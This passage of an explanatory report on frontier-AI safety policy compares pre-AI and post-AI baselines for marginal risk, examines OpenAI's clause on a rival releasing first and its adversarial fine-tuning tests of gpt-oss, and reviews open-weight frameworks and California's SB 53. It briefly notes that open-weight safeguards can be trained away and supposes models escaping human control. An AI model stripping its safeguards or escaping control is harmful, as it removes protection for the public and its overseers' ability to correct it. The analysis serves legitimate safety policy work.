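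Safeguards against the two kinds of harm differ too. Restricting Astra's most advanced functions could keep many attackers from getting zero-days, but it would do much less to stop break-ins that use stolen passwords, because weaker models are good enough for those. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

Evaluators still have a reason to test cyber as a unit, because real attacks combine these activities. A gang may use a stolen password to get into a network and a zero-day to take control of it. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit, so rating each small step alone could miss the danger of the combination. An evaluator can run the tests together and still publish a separate rating for each activity. OpenAI's present system gives a single rating for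 a model's effect on both common crime and attacks on the world's best-protected software.

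## Open-weight releases and the choice of baseline

OpenAI could pause work on Astra, train it to refuse requests and limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It could not have enforced those limits on a model whose weights it had already published, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it, alter it and share the altered copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release.

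This permanence complicates the net-new test. Once someone has published a model that lets amateurs carry out an expert's attack, a second model with the same capability enables a harm that the tools of 2021 did not, but it adds almost nothing to what anyone can already do by downloading the first.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025) named the two kinds of comparison in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

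Testing a new model against a pre-AI baseline measures how much all AI, including that model, has changed the danger, while a post-AI baseline isolates the new model's effect. The two measurements are the same for the first dangerous model, but the difference between them can grow with each later one.

Some risks, such as loss of control, have no pre-AI baseline, as Murray and colleagues note. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues prefer to use marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for harms that it creates. Even for cyberattacks, they found it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own.

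### Five small increases

Alaga and Chen warn that post-AI baselines can make each model look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some crime does $100 million of harm a year without AI. Five companies then each publish an open-weight model, and each model raises the annual harm by 10% from its level just before release.

| Release | Expected harm a year | Rise since the previous release | Rise since before AI |
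|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | None | None |
| First | $110 million | 10% | 10% |
| Second | $121 million | 10% | 21% |
| Third | $133 million | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | $146 million | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | $161 million | 10% | 61% |

If every company accepts any increase below 25%, all five models pass under a post-AI baseline, but the third would fail under a pre-AI baseline. Measuring in dollars does not solve the problem, since no single release adds more than $15 million, even though the five together add $61 million.

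A post-AI limit also gives companies a reason to release models in small steps. A company that published the fifth model straight away would fail the test with a 61% increase, but it could pass by publishing four weaker versions first.

The example assumes that each increase builds on the last. If all five models gave the same help to the same criminals, the first would add 10% and the later ones almost nothing, so evaluators using the post-AI comparison would be right to pass the later ones. Increases accumulate when later models are more capable, reach more people or work well in combination with earlier ones. Evaluators can't assume either pattern without evidence.

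*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with other models can be useful, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could allow risk to grow exponentially. It adds that developers should never decide on an open-weight release by comparing the new model with their own previous open-weight release.

### Which baselines companies use

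The same company may use a pre-AI baseline for one decision and a post-AI baseline for another. The table includes several comparisons with rivals' models that Williams and colleagues found in the 2025 frameworks.

| Company and rule | What the rule helps decide | Comparison | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, net-new criterion | Which domains to track | Tools such as those of 2021, without frontier AI | Pre-AI |
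| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | A model's rating | Tools of 2021 | Pre-AI |
| OpenAI, marginal-risk clause | Which safeguards a model needs | A rival's released model | Post-AI |
| Meta, net-new criterion, 2026 | Which outcomes to cover | A world without general-purpose AI | Pre-AI |
| Google, cyber and manipulation thresholds, 2026 | Whether a model needs more scrutiny | A world without generative AI | Pre-AI |
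| Google, security levels, September 2025 | Protection against model theft | Public models with weaker security | Post-AI |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A model's rating | Available tools, including open-weight models | Post-AI |

The pre-AI baselines differ from one another too. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a baseline fixed at 2021, which also leaves out later progress unrelated to AI. If DNA synthesis became much cheaper after 2021, a novice with a chatbot would do better than one with the tools of 2021, partly because of the cheaper DNA. Meta's baseline would include the cheaper DNA on both sides of the comparison and so isolate AI's contribution. A specialised program that designs proteins might be generative AI but not general-purpose AI, so Meta could count it as an existing tool while Google counts it as part of the new danger.

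OpenAI has kept its 2021 baseline for biology. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 repeats the comparison almost word for word, though by then novices had free access to far better tools than in 2021.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI introduced its marginal-risk clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models in that domain. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened. It must also:

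- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce the change publicly;
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

The clause changes the safeguards but not the rating, so a model rated High stays High whatever rivals do. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, the internal group that reviews a model's safeguards considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments in deciding whether those safeguards are sufficient.

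Safeguards can be expensive, which helps explain why companies want this freedom. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. A competitor that skips such monitoring can spend that money on a better model. The Frontier Model Forum says that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also warns that a moving baseline could lead to gradual escalation, which it calls "risk creep".

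OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's means little if the rival has published its model's weights. Users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a small amount of further training, so almost any safeguard on a closed model would be stronger. The promise sets no minimum beyond that comparison, so most of the protection has to come from the condition on overall risk.

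Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply that condition reliably. A company would have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching those weaker safeguards would make little difference. Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. If the rival's model is closed, a company may also not know about its confidential safeguards. An open-weight model is easier to inspect, but nobody can see how people use downloaded copies.

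The third task is harder still, because potential attackers may not know about the more dangerous model or be able to run it. Suppose 100 people want to misuse AI, and 60 of them can find and operate an unprotected open-weight model. The other 40 know only a famous chatbot. If the chatbot's developer lowers its safeguards to match the open-weight model's, the number of people who can get dangerous help rises from 60 to 100, even though the chatbot offers nothing that the open-weight model doesn't. Attackers might also combine the two models and achieve more than they could with either alone.

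The argument that a rival has already done the damage is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second model with the same flaw exposes more users to such advice. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to rivals' models in some way as of October 2025. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. By October 2024 it had a broader clause that applied if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In September 2025 Google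 removed a line saying that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted them, though it kept a comparison with others for security.

### OpenAI compares its own open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tested the larger model. The researchers assumed that someone would try to make the model more dangerous, so they tried to do that themselves. They trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

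The altered models still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both domains. Wallace and colleagues also compared them with open-weight models from other developers. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the altered gpt-oss, even though it had received no special training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open-weight models, but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

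This test was careful not to rely on refusals by the original model, which would have been poor evidence of safety because users could have trained them away. Tse and colleagues recommend the same general approach, since ordinary tests show only the least that a modified model can do. But a company's researchers may not find every way to improve a model, and people can keep improving it for years after its release.

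OpenAI used both kinds of baseline. The High threshold in biology is measured against the tools of 2021, while the comparison with other open-weight models uses a post-AI baseline. Both supported release, so the case does not show what OpenAI would have done if they had conflicted. Slight increases in biological ability, such as the one from gpt-oss, could also accumulate, because the next developer can include gpt-oss in its baseline and report another slight increase.

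### A framework for models that nobody can recall

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework, published in November 2026, for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They argue that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers can't monitor the users of an open-weight model, block their accounts or repair every copy.

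The framework uses four considerations to set a threshold: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could cope. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more danger than society can absorb, so the result can change as defences improve, as it could under Meta's 2025 description of zero-day attacks. Tse and colleagues offer no formula and recommend an overall judgment.

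As with adapted image models, one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. An evaluator who tests only what a novice could do with the original model would miss this risk.

To assess marginal risk, the framework recommends comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and closed models. It calls for the most intensive testing if the new model exceeds the best closed models, standard testing if it matches them, and lighter measures if it is well below them.

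This ranking saves effort on weak models, but it fits poorly with the framework's case for lower thresholds. If filters and monitoring work, attackers cannot freely use a closed model's abilities. In two years, an open-weight model that matched Claude Mythos 5.1 might be well below the frontier, but it could be the first to give novices that level of help with biological weapons without enforceable safeguards. Other open-weight models would be a better comparison for such a release than closed ones.

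Tse and colleagues partly address this problem with fixed "red lines", which suspend a release regardless of what other models can do. They also acknowledge that small increases can compound across releases and ask developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They do not say how large an increase should prompt a change.

The framework's example of a cautious release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings because of its potential for misuse. Broader access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to change its mind until the weights are online.

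### Public information under California law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model provides if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models, such as the ones that run chatbots.

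The exclusion works like a pre-AI baseline. A developer can rely on it if a textbook contains the same instructions, but not if a rival's open-weight model would write them. A dangerous open-weight release therefore doesn't by itself excuse the next developer from considering the same risk. However, if someone posts an AI model's answer on an ordinary website, a developer could argue that the website is now a public source. It is unclear from the wording whether that argument would succeed.

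Under the exclusion, amplifying harm by making public information easier to find does not count as catastrophic risk. That could leave out much of AI's help to novices. Zhang and colleagues' results suggested that AI was useful partly because it found the right source, and the exclusion could cover a model that did only that. It would be less likely to cover a model that diagnosed why a particular experiment had failed, since no textbook contains that answer. Whether it would cover a model that assembled scattered facts into a working plan depends on what "substantially similar" means.

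OpenAI's compliance document uses a different standard. Its tier for serious help with biological and chemical weapons covers detailed information that a non-specialist would find difficult to obtain from the open internet or manuals. Information can therefore count because it is hard to find, even if it is technically public.

The exclusion also applies only to information, so it does not remove every amplified harm. SB 53 covers cyberattacks and some crimes, including theft by deception, that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, even if the crime is not new. But the harm must pass a threshold in a single incident, which would exclude much ordinary amplification, including most scams, even if the scams together cost billions of dollars.

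### What one decision changes

A company's main reason for using marginal risk is that it controls only its own models. If a dangerous open-weight model is already available and easy to use, restricting a similar one may inconvenience researchers and defenders without stopping any attacks. Safety staff could do more good by working on a danger that their company can still reduce. Williams and colleagues call the general approach sensible but object mainly to using it to lower safeguards after a rival does.

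The objection is that every company can make the same argument, so nobody takes responsibility for the total. Williams and colleagues offer a legal parallel much like the case of the two merged fires. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. In some countries, courts would hold every mine's owner liable.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count models they expect rivals to release, each could behave recklessly because it predicts that the others will. The prediction would then be partly self-fulfilling.

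Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to prevent safety from getting worse. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. Because new trains often replace old ones, a fleet that follows this rule tends to become safer. But people can keep using earlier open-weight models after a new one is released. Even if the new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, it may reach people whom the predecessor didn't.

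### Choosing a domain and approving a release

Much of the disagreement about baselines comes from using one comparison for two decisions. When evaluators choose which domains to test, they need to know where AI could cause serious harm, whichever company builds it. A pre-AI baseline keeps a domain under test after a rival's release, while a post-AI baseline would bring back the flaw that Meta removed from its criterion in 2026.

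Approving a release requires a second comparison, to show what the company's own decision would change. The Frontier Model Forum says the choice between fixed and moving baselines arises mainly when a developer decides whether it can safely deploy a model or train it further. A post-AI estimate helps with that decision, but the company also needs a limit on the total rise in risk since before AI, so that small increases can't add up indefinitely.

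The two comparisons will sometimes conflict. Suppose a sixth model in the earlier example would add only 1%, but the companies had agreed never to let harm rise more than 50% above its pre-AI level. The fifth release has already exceeded that limit. Holding back the sixth would prevent a further $1.6 million of harm a year but leave the existing $61 million increase in place. If the sixth model would be very useful, its developer has a reasonable case for an exception. But exceeding the limit would still show that the domain needs action beyond any one company.

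Alaga and Chen recommend preparing to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Because nobody can withdraw open-weight models once they are released, much of that preparation has to happen outside AI companies, for instance through better screening of DNA orders or faster software repairs.

Pre-AI baselines get harder to recreate for experiments each year, because search engines now add AI-written answers and websites are filling with AI-written text that didn't exist in 2021. Almost every new model may also eventually exceed a threshold based on 2021 tools, and the threshold would then no longer help a company distinguish one release from another. A company can add a higher threshold, as OpenAI does with Critical, without changing the baseline.
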